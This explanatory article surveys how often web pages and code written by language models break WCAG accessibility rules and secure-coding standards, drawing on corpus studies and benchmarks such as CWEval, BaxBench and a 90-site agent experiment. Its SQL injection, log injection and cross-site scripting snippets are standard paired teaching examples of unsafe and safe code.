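# Training coding models to follow standards that most existing code breaks: web accessibility and secure coding

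## The two standards and how far existing code departs from them

A code-generating language model writes software from a description in ordinary language. It learns to do this mostly from a corpus, a very large body of code and text that its developers collect largely from public websites and repositories. There are written standards for what code must do beyond working, and a lot of public code breaks them. A model asked to meet such a standard has therefore been trained on many examples of code that breaks it.

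The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out what a web page needs so that disabled people can use it. Secure-coding rules, the best known of which come from OWASP and CERT, set out how to write programs that are hard for attackers to exploit. Violations of either are easy to miss, which probably explains much of why so many survive. A page with badly marked-up form fields looks normal to a sighted author, and a vulnerable program gives correct answers to honest users.

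### What WCAG requires

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards, develops the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) through a working group of its Web Accessibility Initiative. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the current version, 2.2, was published in October 2023 and has 13 guidelines under four principles: pages should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline states a broad aim and is divided into numbered success criteria. Each criterion is a single testable requirement with a level of A, AA or AAA. Version 2.2 has 86 criteria, 55 of them at levels A and AA.

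The levels are cumulative. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, explains that a site claiming AA conformance must meet every A and every AA criterion. One unlabelled field on an otherwise perfect page is enough to fail.

Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between text and its background. The ratio is

$$\frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

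where $L_1$ is the relative luminance (roughly, the brightness on a scale from 0 to 1) of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker. It runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives the reasoning behind the number. Older ergonomic standards put the minimum for ordinary vision at 3:1. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at around age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Large text needs only 3:1, and logos, pure decoration and inactive buttons are exempt. Rounding up is not allowed. The grey with the colour code #777777 comes to 4.48:1 on white and fails, while #767676, which looks the same to nearly everyone, comes to 4.54:1 and passes.

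Criterion 1.1.1, at level A, covers text alternatives, which are words attached to an image in the page's code so that a screen reader (software that reads pages aloud) can speak them. In HTML, they go in the `alt` attribute, as in `<img src="chart.png" alt="Sales doubled from 2020 to 2024">`.

Form labels are a little more intricate, because several criteria bear on them. Here are two ways to ask for an email address:

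```html
Email <input type="email" name="email">

<label for="email">Email</label>
<input type="email" id="email" name="email">
```

Both versions show the word "Email" next to a box, but only the second links the two in the code, which a screen reader needs to reliably announce what the box is for. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.2 Labels or Instructions (Level A)*, the first version can satisfy 3.3.2, which requires a visible label, and still fail 1.3.1, which requires correct markup. A developer can also make the reverse mistake by giving the field a hidden name that only assistive software picks up, which satisfies 4.1.2 but leaves sighted users with an unexplained box.

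Lawmakers cite WCAG because its requirements can be tested and its dated versions do not change. In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline for larger governments from April 2026 to April 2027, and for smaller ones to April 2028. The department said it had overestimated their staff and technology. It also objected that the fixed text of WCAG links to supporting pages that W3C can revise at any time, so a public body might not know what counts as compliance.

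European law applies WCAG through the technical standard EN 301 549. The new September 2026 version of that standard replaces WCAG 2.1 with WCAG 2.2. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) expected this version to take legal effect on 16 December 2026, after which organisations that meet it would be presumed to comply with the EU's two main accessibility laws.

### What the secure-coding rules require

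*Secure Coding Practices*, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) Foundation, is a 17-page checklist for any programming language. It lists requirements for the programmer rather than descriptions of attacks. The fourteen areas it covers include input validation, database security, and error handling and logging.

CERT's standards, published by the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, are more detailed and come in editions for particular languages. Each rule has an identifier and a statement of the requirement, usually followed by pairs of code samples, one that breaks the rule and an equivalent one that follows it. IDS00-J, for instance, is the Java rule against SQL injection. SEI distinguishes rules, which are binding for anyone who adopts the standard, from recommendations, which are guidance.

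The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains, starts from the other end. It gives a number to each type of mistake, whatever the language or product. CWE-89 is SQL injection and CWE-117 is log injection. So OWASP and CERT tell a programmer what to do, and CWE supplies the name for what went wrong when the programmer did something else. (A similar abbreviation, CVE, labels one particular flaw in one particular product.)

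SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Injection becomes possible when a program builds a query by gluing a user's text into it:

```python
# breaks the rule
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# follows the rule
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the quotation mark in the first version closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the database returns every user. In the second version, the database receives the command and the name separately, so it searches for a user with that exact name.

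Log injection has the same cause with a milder result:

```python
# breaks the rule
logging.info("Login failed for " + user)

# follows the rule
logging.info("Login failed for %r", user)
```

An attacker can use a user name containing a line break to add a second line to the log, such as a record of a successful login that never happened. The `%r` in the safe version prints the line break as a visible code, which keeps the entry on one line. In both examples, the safe and unsafe versions work for ordinary names, so tests that use only ordinary names won't reveal the difference.

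### Checkers and exploit tests

Almost every figure about these standards comes from automatic tests, because nobody can read a million pages or a hundred million files by hand. A checker is a program that looks for rule violations. WebAIM's WAVE and Deque's axe-core examine a page as a browser has built it and look for problems such as images without an `alt` attribute or text whose contrast ratio is too low. CodeQL, GitHub's security checker, traces data through source code without running the program. It raises an alert if text from a user can reach a database query without going through a step that makes it safe.

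A page or program can pass an automated checker without conforming to the standard, because the checker detects only some faults. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of a yearly survey of the web, cites a British government comparison in which every automated tool found fewer than half of the accessibility errors. Many criteria have no automated test, and others have one that covers only the easier part. A checker can detect whether an image has a text alternative and flag a suspicious one, such as "image" or a file name, but it cannot determine whether a fluent description fits the picture. It also cannot easily determine whether someone using only a keyboard will get stuck halfway down the page. Security checkers miss faults for similar reasons, and they also flag code that is safe.

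An exploit test checks security more directly, by running the program on an attack input and seeing whether the attack works. For the database example, it would submit the string with the stray quotation mark and check whether other people's records come back. If they do, the program is vulnerable. If they don't, the program has resisted that one attack but may still be vulnerable to others. A program that crashes on every input would also pass, so exploit tests need ordinary functional tests beside them. Accessibility has no close equivalent. The nearest is a person working through the page with a screen reader, which is slow and hard to repeat at scale.

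### How much of the web breaks WCAG

Every year since 2019, WebAIM has run WAVE on the home pages of the million most visited sites. The 2026 scan found WCAG failures on 95.9% of them. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before. Because WAVE detects only some failures, WebAIM put the share of pages that fully conform at "certainly lower than 4.1%", as reproduced in Accesibilidad en la Web's *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026).

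The trend is close to flat. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) lists the yearly shares, which fell slowly from 97.8% in 2019 to 94.8% in 2025 and then rose again. Ott thinks a statistician would call the latest rise normal variation. But with a million pages, the random error on such a share is only about 0.02 percentage points, which is too small to explain the rise. Changes in which sites make the list might explain it.

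Six types of error make up 96% of the errors WAVE detected: low contrast, missing text alternatives, missing form labels, empty links, empty buttons and undeclared page language. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found low-contrast text on 83.9% of home pages, missing text alternatives on over half and unlabelled form inputs on 51%. These are basic mistakes, and mostly easy to fix. HTTP Archive, which crawls 17 million sites a month and tests them with axe-core, found a similar pattern. Only 31% of mobile sites passed its contrast test in 2025. The median site in the same survey still scored over 85% on Google's overall accessibility scale, so a high overall score is weak evidence of conformance.

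The share of bad pages may be the wrong number to look at for a model that learns from this material, because a model writes a page piece by piece, and most pieces of most pages are fine. The average home page in 2026 had 1,437 elements (units of a page, such as images or buttons), and just under 4% of them had a detected error. In WebAIM (2025), 18.5% of images lacked a text alternative and 34.2% of form inputs lacked a proper label. The good pattern is more common for both, but pages still fail because they contain so many elements that could have an error. If each image had an independent 18.5% chance of lacking its text alternative, a page with ten images would get all of them right about 13% of the time.

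The number of errors also varies widely between pages. In the same 2025 survey, pages under the .gov domain averaged 19.6 errors and shopping pages averaged 71.2, while nearly a quarter of all pages had five or fewer. A corpus drawn from the web contains plenty of reasonably careful work but very little that would pass a full audit.

### How much public code is insecure

No survey of this quality exists for security. The closest is *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025), which examined The Stack v2, a large open collection of source code that developers use to train coding models. Jahanshahi and Mockus matched its files against World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public repositories, to find files that had later been changed. If the commit message for a change cited a CVE number, they counted the older version of the file as vulnerable.

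The cleaned and deduplicated edition of the dataset has about 87 million files. For 19,944 of them, it contains an old version with a known flaw that a later version fixed. The fixes covered 6,947 distinct CVEs. Many of the fixes had been available for years when the dataset came out in 2024, since the median date of the updates across all changed files was June 2020.

That is about one file in 4,400, but the figure isn't directly comparable with WebAIM's 95.9%. The method catches a flaw only if someone discovered it, obtained a CVE number for it, repaired it and cited the number in the note. CVEs go mostly to software that other people use. In the full dataset, 58% of the files were first versions that nobody ever changed, so they could have no record of a repair. The count is therefore a minimum, and the true rate could be many times higher. It is very plausible that a great deal of public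 code ignores secure-coding rules, but there is much less measurement to support that claim than the one about the web.

The web figure is also an imperfect measure of the code in training sets, because WebAIM covers live home pages. Training sets mix crawled pages, repositories, tutorials and documentation, in proportions that the leading developers mostly don't disclose.

### Why a model tends to copy common practice

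A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of a few characters each. In its first and longest stage of training it sees a stretch of the corpus, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and then has its internal weights adjusted so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. Over the whole corpus this procedure pushes down the quantity

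$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If, in a certain kind of context, 18.5% of images have no `alt`, the ideal predictor gives the version without `alt` a probability of 18.5%. Nothing in the formula refers to WCAG or CERT. A violation that is common in the corpus counts as a correct prediction.

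A model probably won't make errors at exactly the rate found in its training corpus. If it always picks the most likely token, a pattern used 80% of the time in the corpus will appear 100% of the time in its output. This removes errors where the correct pattern is in the majority and makes them constant where it is not. Context also matters, because a model continuing a carefully written file will tend to follow the patterns common in such files. Colour contrast is a different case, because the text and background colours may be set in different places, and whether the pair reaches 4.5:1 depends on a calculation that does not appear in the nearby code.

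The corpus also contains the standards, CERT's paired examples and many tutorials on SQL injection. A model can therefore learn to state a rule and still habitually break it in the code it writes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) assumes that models trained on public code reproduce its insecurity, and notes that different models make broadly the same errors. Shared errors are consistent with that assumption, but they would also appear if the models had all learned the rules and applied them only when a prompt called for them. Jahanshahi and Mockus are more cautious and write that no one has yet directly validated the link between flaws in a training set and flaws in a model's output.

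After a model has learned to predict existing code, developers and users can move it away from the corpus average in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples or rewards, so the model no longer matches the frequencies of the public web. In reinforcement learning, which is a form of fine-tuning, the model writes code, a checker, a test or another model scores it, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Specification prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts the standard, or a demand to meet it, in the model's instructions, which changes the context for every token that follows. With tool feedback, a checker or test runs on the finished code and the model uses the findings to repair it. This can catch a grey that is one step too light, whatever the model has learned about greys, as long as the tool tests for it.

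## How often generated web pages break the accessibility guidelines

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and test its own work. People with no programming background now use such agents to build whole websites from a description, often without looking at the code. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had agents build 90 websites, and automatic checkers found WCAG violations in all of them.

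### Ninety websites built by coding agents

The agents worked on three projects: a course catalogue with embedded documents and videos, a meal planner full of forms, and a travel journal with charts of a trip's expenses. The prompts were 225 to 680 words long. They listed the required features and let the agent decide how to build them, so the agent had to consider accessibility without being asked.

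Huq and colleagues tested 22 combinations of agent program (Codex, Claude Code or OpenCode), model (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen 3.8 Max) and reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. Each combination built all three projects once, except for four that built them three times, for a total of 90 sites.

Huq and colleagues used scripts to operate each site as a visitor would, for example by creating a recipe, adding it to the weekly plan and ticking items off the shopping list. The scripts took snapshots along the way. These included content that appears only after a click, such as a recipe form, which most accessibility scans miss because they check a page only as it first loads. Three checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access Accessibility Checker and QualWeb) examined the snapshots, and the researchers merged the findings element by element.

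Eighty of the 90 sites passed every functional test, but on average a site had 80.43 elements with a violation and broke 3.61 different success criteria. The number of violating elements per site ranged from two to 425.

### How a site can score 88 and still fail

Huq and colleagues also gave each site an accessibility score from 0 to 100:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{VP + CB}{2}\right)$$

$VP$, violation prevalence, is the share of the site's elements with at least one detected violation. $CB$, criterion breadth, is the number of different success criteria the site broke, divided by the number the three checkers cover. The researchers added $CB$ because a single type of error, repeated across a page, can inflate $VP$.

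The mean score was 88.33, which means that the sum of $VP$ and $CB$ averaged about 23%. The published averages imply that roughly 14 points of this came from $VP$ and 9 from $CB$. They also imply that the checkers cover about 40 criteria, compared with the 55 in WCAG 2.2 at levels A and AA.

A site scores 100 only if both terms are zero. Suppose a site has 400 elements and its only fault is one caption in slightly too pale a grey. Then $VP$ is 1/400, $CB$ is about 1/40, and the score is 98.6. The site still doesn't conform, because conformance allows no failures. A course catalogue got the best score in the experiment, 97.24, but every course catalogue broke at least two criteria.

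The score also drops only slightly when a site breaks many different criteria. The most that any site broke was eight, which would lower its score by only about ten points. The formula gives all elements equal weight, so a date in pale text counts as much as a "Save" button with no name that a screen reader can read. The score is a reasonable way to compare sites built to the same brief, but it doesn't measure how close a site is to being usable.

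### Which criteria the sites broke

The sites broke 13 criteria between them. These are the nine that failed most often:

| Success criterion | What it requires | Sites that broke it (of 90) | Violating elements per affected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | Text stands out enough from its background | 90 | 62.7 |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | Assistive software can read each control's name, type and state | 58 | 14.9 |
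| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | Structure that is visible on the page also exists in its code | 37 | 5.4 |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | A control's name in the code contains its visible text | 36 | 8.7 |
| 3.1.1 Language of Page | The code states the page's language | 29 | 1.0 |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | Everything works from a keyboard | 22 | 1.3 |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | Images and charts have text alternatives | 21 | 7.0 |
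| 2.5.8 Target Size (Minimum) | Controls are large enough or far enough apart | 13 | 10.0 |
| 2.4.1 Bypass Blocks | Users can skip repeated parts such as menus | 11 | 2.2 |

Low contrast accounts for about 78% of the violating elements, mostly in secondary text such as table headings, dates, navigation tabs, helper text and captions. Huq and colleagues suspect that many of these errors share a cause. Web developers usually define a few named colours once and reuse them everywhere, so one grey with too little contrast can cause violations in sixty elements. If that is right, the element count greatly overstates the number of separate mistakes, and changing a line or two of code might remove most of the violations. Pale secondary text is also very common on sites that people design, so the models may just be copying that style.

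The other errors depended much more on what the agent was building. All 30 meal planners broke 4.1.2, and in 27 of them some form fields lacked a reliable name or label. In 18 course catalogues, a keyboard user could not reach a scrolling region of the page. Charts had accessibility errors in 25 of the travel journals, typically because the code gave screen readers no usable description of them. These charts also caused most of the failures of 1.1.1. The language failures occurred in 29 of the 30 catalogues and nowhere else, which suggests a cause specific to that project, perhaps the documents it embeds.

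Some violations look like attempts at accessibility. One catalogue had a button along these lines (simplified here):

```html
<button aria-label="Go to course catalog">
  EpochHistory, in context
</button>
```

The `aria-label` attribute replaces the button's visible text as its name for assistive software. A screen-reader user hears a helpful description, but a voice-control user who reads the visible text and says "click EpochHistory" may get no response because no control has that name.

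### What three blind testers found

Huq and colleagues recruited three blind people through a mailing list for blind and visually impaired professionals and gave them tasks to complete on the sites. For each project, the testers tried one site built under the ordinary conditions, from the top quarter of accessibility scores. (They also tried versions built with a Skill, an instruction file that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills raised the average score but produced no site free of violations.)

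| Project | Problems reported by each tester | Violating elements found by checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 4, 2, 3 | 6 |
| Meal planner | 10, 7, 5 | 15 |
| Travel journal | 2, 2, 3 | 25 |

Every tester ran into at least two problems on every site, even though these were among the better sites. The travel journal had the most flagged elements but the fewest reported problems. Contrast is a likely reason, since it accounts for most of what the checkers flag but doesn't affect someone who cannot see the screen. The planner required a lot of form-filling, and a badly labelled form can stop a blind user completely. Three testers and three sites are too few to be conclusive, but they show that a site's violation count can be a poor guide to how hard a particular person will find it to use.

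### Differences between models

When Huq and colleagues ran all four models in all three agent programs at high effort, average scores differed significantly by model (p = 0.013, nine sites per model): 92.85 for Sonnet 5, 90.20 for DeepSeek, 89.19 for Qwen and 84.77 for GPT-5.6. Neither the agent program nor reasoning effort had a detectable effect. The average rose only from 88.06 at low effort to 89.47 at high effort.

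Scores also varied a lot by chance. When the same combination built the same site three times, the best and worst scores were 6.6 points apart on average. The averages for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen are within four points of each other, so their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. GPT's low ranking looks more reliable.

### Tests on single pages

AIMAC, the AI Model Accessibility Checker, gives models the simpler task of writing one page. The Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation launched it with the software company ServiceNow in May 2025. According to the foundation's *Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation Launches AI Accessibility Checker with ServiceNow* (2025), it was meant to let companies test and demonstrate how accessible their models' output is. The founders hoped that developers, who already compete on published benchmarks, would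 compete on this one too.

In the podcast episode *AIMAC*, McErlean and Devon explain how the project they lead tests the accessibility of web pages generated by models. A standing instruction tells the model that it is the lead web developer at a digital agency and should create a one-page website. A second prompt sets the subject, such as sport or real estate. Neither gives guidance on accessibility. Each of the 37 models creates a page on each of 28 subjects, for a total of 1,036 pages. The program runs axe-core on each page and converts the violations into a "debt" score, where lower is better.

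The ranking that McErlean and Devon read out covers models from around the start of 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro came first with a debt of 2.77, followed by GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.2, both at 3.05. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 19th with about 4.7, and Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's flagship, came last. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $95 for its 28 pages but scored only slightly better than GPT-5.2 Codex, which cost $1.94.

OpenAI's models took the top four places on AIMAC, and Anthropic's ranked in the middle. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, the Anthropic model came first of four and the OpenAI model came last. The two evaluations used different model versions, tasks and scoring, any of which could explain the reversal. Neither ranking is likely to be a reliable guide for choosing a model to write accessible code.

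Unlike the agents' websites, some AIMAC pages had no detected errors. These included GPT-5.2 Pro's pages on business, careers and education, among other subjects, but its sports page had 26 violations, 25 serious and one critical. Clean results are easier to get in AIMAC because it examines one static page with one checker, while Huq and colleagues used three checkers and tested each site in many states.

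The podcast also includes a demonstration by Jennison Asuncion, who is blind and co-founded the awareness day with Devon. Asuncion used a screen reader to try a real-estate page generated by Gemini 3 Flash. At the mortgage calculator, the screen reader announced an edit box containing "500000" and then another containing "6.5", without a label for either number. Asuncion later found the words "Loan amount" while reading the page line by line. The code had not linked them to the box, which is the same mistake as in the earlier email example.

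A third test, Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report*, comes closer to measuring conformance because it gives the share of samples that pass. Eight models generated 1,280 samples from 32 prompts without accessibility instructions, and 12% passed. The best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 25%. The hardest task was a shopping home page with a dark colour scheme, written in React, a popular framework for building interfaces. No sample passed it, and the average attempt had 15.55 WCAG failures. A post about the benchmark, *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then among the newest models, also failed by default.

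A pass rate of 12% on these tasks is compatible with 0 out of 90 on whole websites. If a site had three pages and each had an independent 12% chance of passing, all three would pass about once in 580 attempts. Real pages on one site share colours and components, so their results aren't independent, but a larger site still has more chances to fail.

*Can generative AI create accessible web code?* (Abu Doush and Kassem, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o, Copilot Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 on eleven separate components, including a login form, a checkbox and a table with several headers. Even for these small pieces of a page, the models often needed further prompting before a component complied fully. Those models are now old, and the newer results above are better evidence about current ones.

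### Whether people do any better

Nearly all popular home pages fail WebAIM's scan too, so a high failure rate for models doesn't show that they write less accessible pages than the people whose code they learned from.

To compare people and models on the same task, one group of researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B regenerate the files that shape the interface in ten real web projects, then audited the results with IBM's accessibility checker. According to Huq and colleagues' summary of earlier research on generated code, which includes this experiment, models write slightly more accessible code than humans, but their code still violates many criteria.

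The models' weak point in that experiment was ARIA, a set of extra HTML attributes, such as `aria-label`, that describe elements to assistive software. When the researchers asked for accessible code, the models added more ARIA and made more ARIA errors. These attributes are easy to get wrong because many of them must be consistent with other parts of the page. For example, an element marked as a menu must contain elements marked as menu items. The one critical violation on GPT-5.2 Pro's sports page was of this type, and Huq and colleagues found malformed grids or menus in six of the 30 meal planners. Ordinary HTML elements such as `<button>` give assistive software the right information automatically, and Huq and colleagues recommend that agents use them wherever possible.

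AIMAC also shows how models' errors differ from people's. Low contrast made up 83% of the violations and empty links about 10%. Missing text alternatives, which affect over half of popular home pages, were too rare to make the list, as was a missing page language. Devon recalled that no model had left out text alternatives, but Asuncion's demonstration included a sports page by Gemini 3 Pro on which none of the team icons had one.

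A model that favours the most common way of writing each piece of a page would produce roughly this pattern, because most images on human-written pages have a text alternative, but no similarly common coding habit guarantees good contrast. Post-training could also have produced the pattern, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

I would give the raw totals from Huq and colleagues and from WebAIM, which seem to favour people, much less weight than the experiment in which people and models built the same interfaces. Huq and colleagues' generated sites averaged 80 violating elements, with about 14% of elements affected. WebAIM found an average of 56 errors per home page, with just under 4% of elements affected. But WebAIM runs one checker on one page, while Huq and colleagues combined three checkers and collected errors from every stage of a visit. The two projects may also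 count elements differently.

### How typical these results are

*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 peer-reviewed studies published up to November 2025. Many of them used models to find or repair accessibility errors rather than to write new pages, so the review doesn't give an average failure rate for generated pages. Reported results vary widely, and most of the studies tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 in 18 studies and ChatGPT in 11.

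The findings agree more closely on the narrower question of new code. Besides the test of eleven components, Huq and colleagues cite a study of websites that developers wrote with help from ChatGPT and another of the commercial site builders Wix and Framer. In all three, the generated code had accessibility problems. The results for 2026 models are similar, but they come from larger tests and from agents that could have checked their own work. None of the 90 baseline runs included an accessibility check.

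Researchers have studied text alternatives more than contrast, although current models fail more often on contrast. Aljedaani and Mollik's review found 21 studies of missing or vague text alternatives, the most of any problem, followed by 16 of contrast. Missing text alternatives have since become uncommon in generated pages, except on charts, while contrast remains the most common failure in both AIMAC and the 90 websites.

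Shared tests were also scarce, and only one of the 33 studies presented a benchmark. *A11y-Bench* (Tschoner, 2025) tests repair, using 51 accessibility bugs that developers had fixed in three popular open-source projects. A model receives the faulty code and has to produce a patch that passes the project's own tests. This is harder than writing a new page in one respect, because the model must work within a large codebase that someone else designed. The benchmark also does not rely on a general-purpose checker to decide whether the repair worked.

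Only nine of the 33 studies list disabled participants, nearly all of them blind or with low vision, and one of the nine had just one disabled participant. None lists anyone with a motor impairment, although people who cannot use a mouse would be among the first to notice a scrolling region that the keyboard cannot reach.

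## How often generated code is vulnerable

GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model, in June 2021. By August, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) had found that about 40% of 1,689 programs Copilot generated were vulnerable.

Current models write working code far more reliably than Copilot did. Estimates of how often the code is also secure depend heavily on who is measuring and how. Published success rates for 2026 models range from less than a fifth of tasks to more than nine in ten.

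### From checking snippets to attacking programs

Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs, or scenarios, each of which a careless continuation could make vulnerable. In one, the missing code had to remove a subscriber's email address from a database. Copilot generated up to 25 continuations for each scenario. The researchers checked most of the results with CodeQL and the rest by hand, looking only for the weakness that each scenario was meant to test. Of the 57 usable programs from three SQL injection scenarios, 33 were vulnerable. In another scenario, Copilot had to write C code that lists the contents of a folder the user names, and all 21 programs let the user run other commands.

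The researchers did not test whether the programs worked. If a prompt called for deleting a record and Copilot wrote code that updated one instead, the program could still count as safe. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *CWEval* that a model could do well on this kind of test by writing functions that do nothing.

They also objected to using a checker to decide whether code is secure. One CodeQL rule looks for unsafe ways of checking a web address. In their example, it caught two vulnerable programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. An exploit test avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on how the code is written.

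### How CWEval and BaxBench work

CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWEs. Each task asks for a short piece of code, such as a function that handles a redirect to a user-supplied web address. The model receives a description, the function's name with its inputs and outputs, and sometimes a few examples. The prompt never mentions security, but it does make clear that the address comes from a user, since otherwise there would be nothing to defend against. Peng and colleagues even avoided variable names containing "safe" or "unsafe".

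Each generated program then goes through functional tests and security tests. The security tests attempt exploits, and besides the program's output, they may check whether it hangs, reads memory it shouldn't, or damages data. Every task also comes with two sample solutions. One passes every test, which shows that the task can be done securely. The other works but fails a security test, which shows that a program can do the task and still be vulnerable.

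Researchers still use CWEval to test recent models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses it partly because the benchmark tests a model without the extra layers of a coding agent.

BaxBench asks for much more code. A backend is the part of a web application that runs on the server, stores the data and answers requests from strangers. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, wrote 28 descriptions of small backends, including a calculator, a message board and a store for credit card numbers. A model has to build each one in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web applications) across six languages, which gives 28 × 14 = 392 tasks. Each task runs as follows:

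1. The model receives a precise list of the requests that the application must answer and the form of each reply. The standard prompt does not mention security.
2. The test software starts the generated application in an isolated container.
3. Functional tests send it valid and invalid requests and check the replies.
4. Attack scripts send malicious requests, such as a file name that leads out of the permitted folder. Other scripts open the application's files and database to look for unprotected passwords.

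Even a small program like the calculator can be dangerous. It receives an arithmetic expression as text, such as `2*(3+4)`, and returns the result. In many languages, the shortest solution is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs any text as program code. This gives the correct answer every time, but it also lets a visitor run their own code on the server.

### Three ways to count the results

Let $F$ be the share of programs that work and $J$ the share that work and also resist the exploit tests. $J$ is the joint pass rate. Two other useful numbers follow from these:

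$$\text{functionality-security gap} = F - J \qquad\qquad \text{insecure share of working code} = \frac{F - J}{F}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 work and 52 both work and are secure. The joint pass rate is 52%. The gap is 80 − 52 = 28 percentage points, and 28/80 = 35% of the working programs are insecure. The 35% figure is the most relevant to someone who tries a program, sees that it works and puts it online.

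The gap between the share of a model's programs that work and the share that both work and are secure can be misleading when models differ a lot in ability. A model with rates of 90% and 60% has a gap of 30 points, and so does one with rates of 40% and 10%. But a third of the first model's working programs are insecure, compared with three quarters of the second's.

GPT-4o's results on CWEval were close to the invented example. 80.8% of its programs worked and 50.2% both worked and were secure, so 38% of the working programs were insecure. Vero and colleagues tested 11 models on BaxBench in early 2025, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best joint pass rate, at 35%.

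Papers write the joint pass rate as func-sec@1 or sec_pass@1, where the 1 stands for one attempt per task. More generally, if a model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass both kinds of test, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes both is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For $k = 1$ this is $c/n$. With ten attempts, GPT-4o's score on CWEval rises from 50% to 65%, but a user benefits only if they can tell which of the ten programs is secure.

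### Veracode's 2026 figures

In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models wrote secure code in 56% of tests on average. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. The prompts did not mention security, and the models worked without agents or human review. Veracode sells security testing, so it has an obvious interest in raising alarm, as The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) notes.

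The average conceals very large differences between weaknesses:

| Weakness | Average share of secure results |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

Cross-site scripting happens when a page includes a user's text without making it harmless first:

```python
# vulnerable
return "<p>Hello " + name + "</p>"

# secure
return "<p>Hello " + escape(name) + "</p>"
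```

If someone enters a name containing a `<script>` tag, the first version sends the script to whoever opens the page, and their browser runs it. The fix is no harder than the one for SQL injection, yet models applied it far less often, possibly because database tutorials routinely teach the safe way to build a query, while a lot of ordinary code prints or logs text unchanged. Veracode suggests instead that some flaws are harder to avoid because the model has to understand how a user's input moves through the program. We can't tell from pass rates alone which explanation is right.

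Veracode's 56% average also depends on its mix of tasks and on weighting all models and tasks equally. A test containing only SQL injection and cryptography would have averaged about 85%, and one containing only the other two weaknesses would have averaged about 14%.

The published averages of 51% for coding-specialised models and 52% for general-purpose models cannot combine to give the headline figure of 56%. The subgroup figures presumably cover a different set of models.

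Veracode reports a 56% security rate and finds that nearly all the code is free of syntax errors. Code without syntax errors can still fail to work, so the 56% is not the share of code that is both secure and working.

### Functions in real Java projects

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 105 functions from 30 Java repositories. Each function had a vulnerability that CodeQL had detected and human experts had confirmed. Models received a neutral description of each function and had to write it again. The joint pass rate was below 6% for all five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

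The joint rate, the share of programs that both worked and were secure, was low largely because most of the code didn't work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best functional rate, at 16.2%, so its joint rate could not have been higher than that even with perfect security. The basic prompt included a worked example but no code retrieved from the project, which makes it hard to write a function that fits. Of Claude's programs that did work, over 60% were insecure.

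RealSec-bench scans each new function with the checker CodeQL, and a panel of language models then reviews any warnings. Of 89 warnings that people had examined by hand, 45% were correct. After the panel's review, 82% of the remaining warnings were correct, and nearly all the real flaws were still flagged. More than half of the benchmark's tasks (56%) concern log injection, the weakness on which models did worst in Veracode's tests.

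All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and none could explore the project or run its tests. Coding agents can do both.

### What coding agents do in large projects

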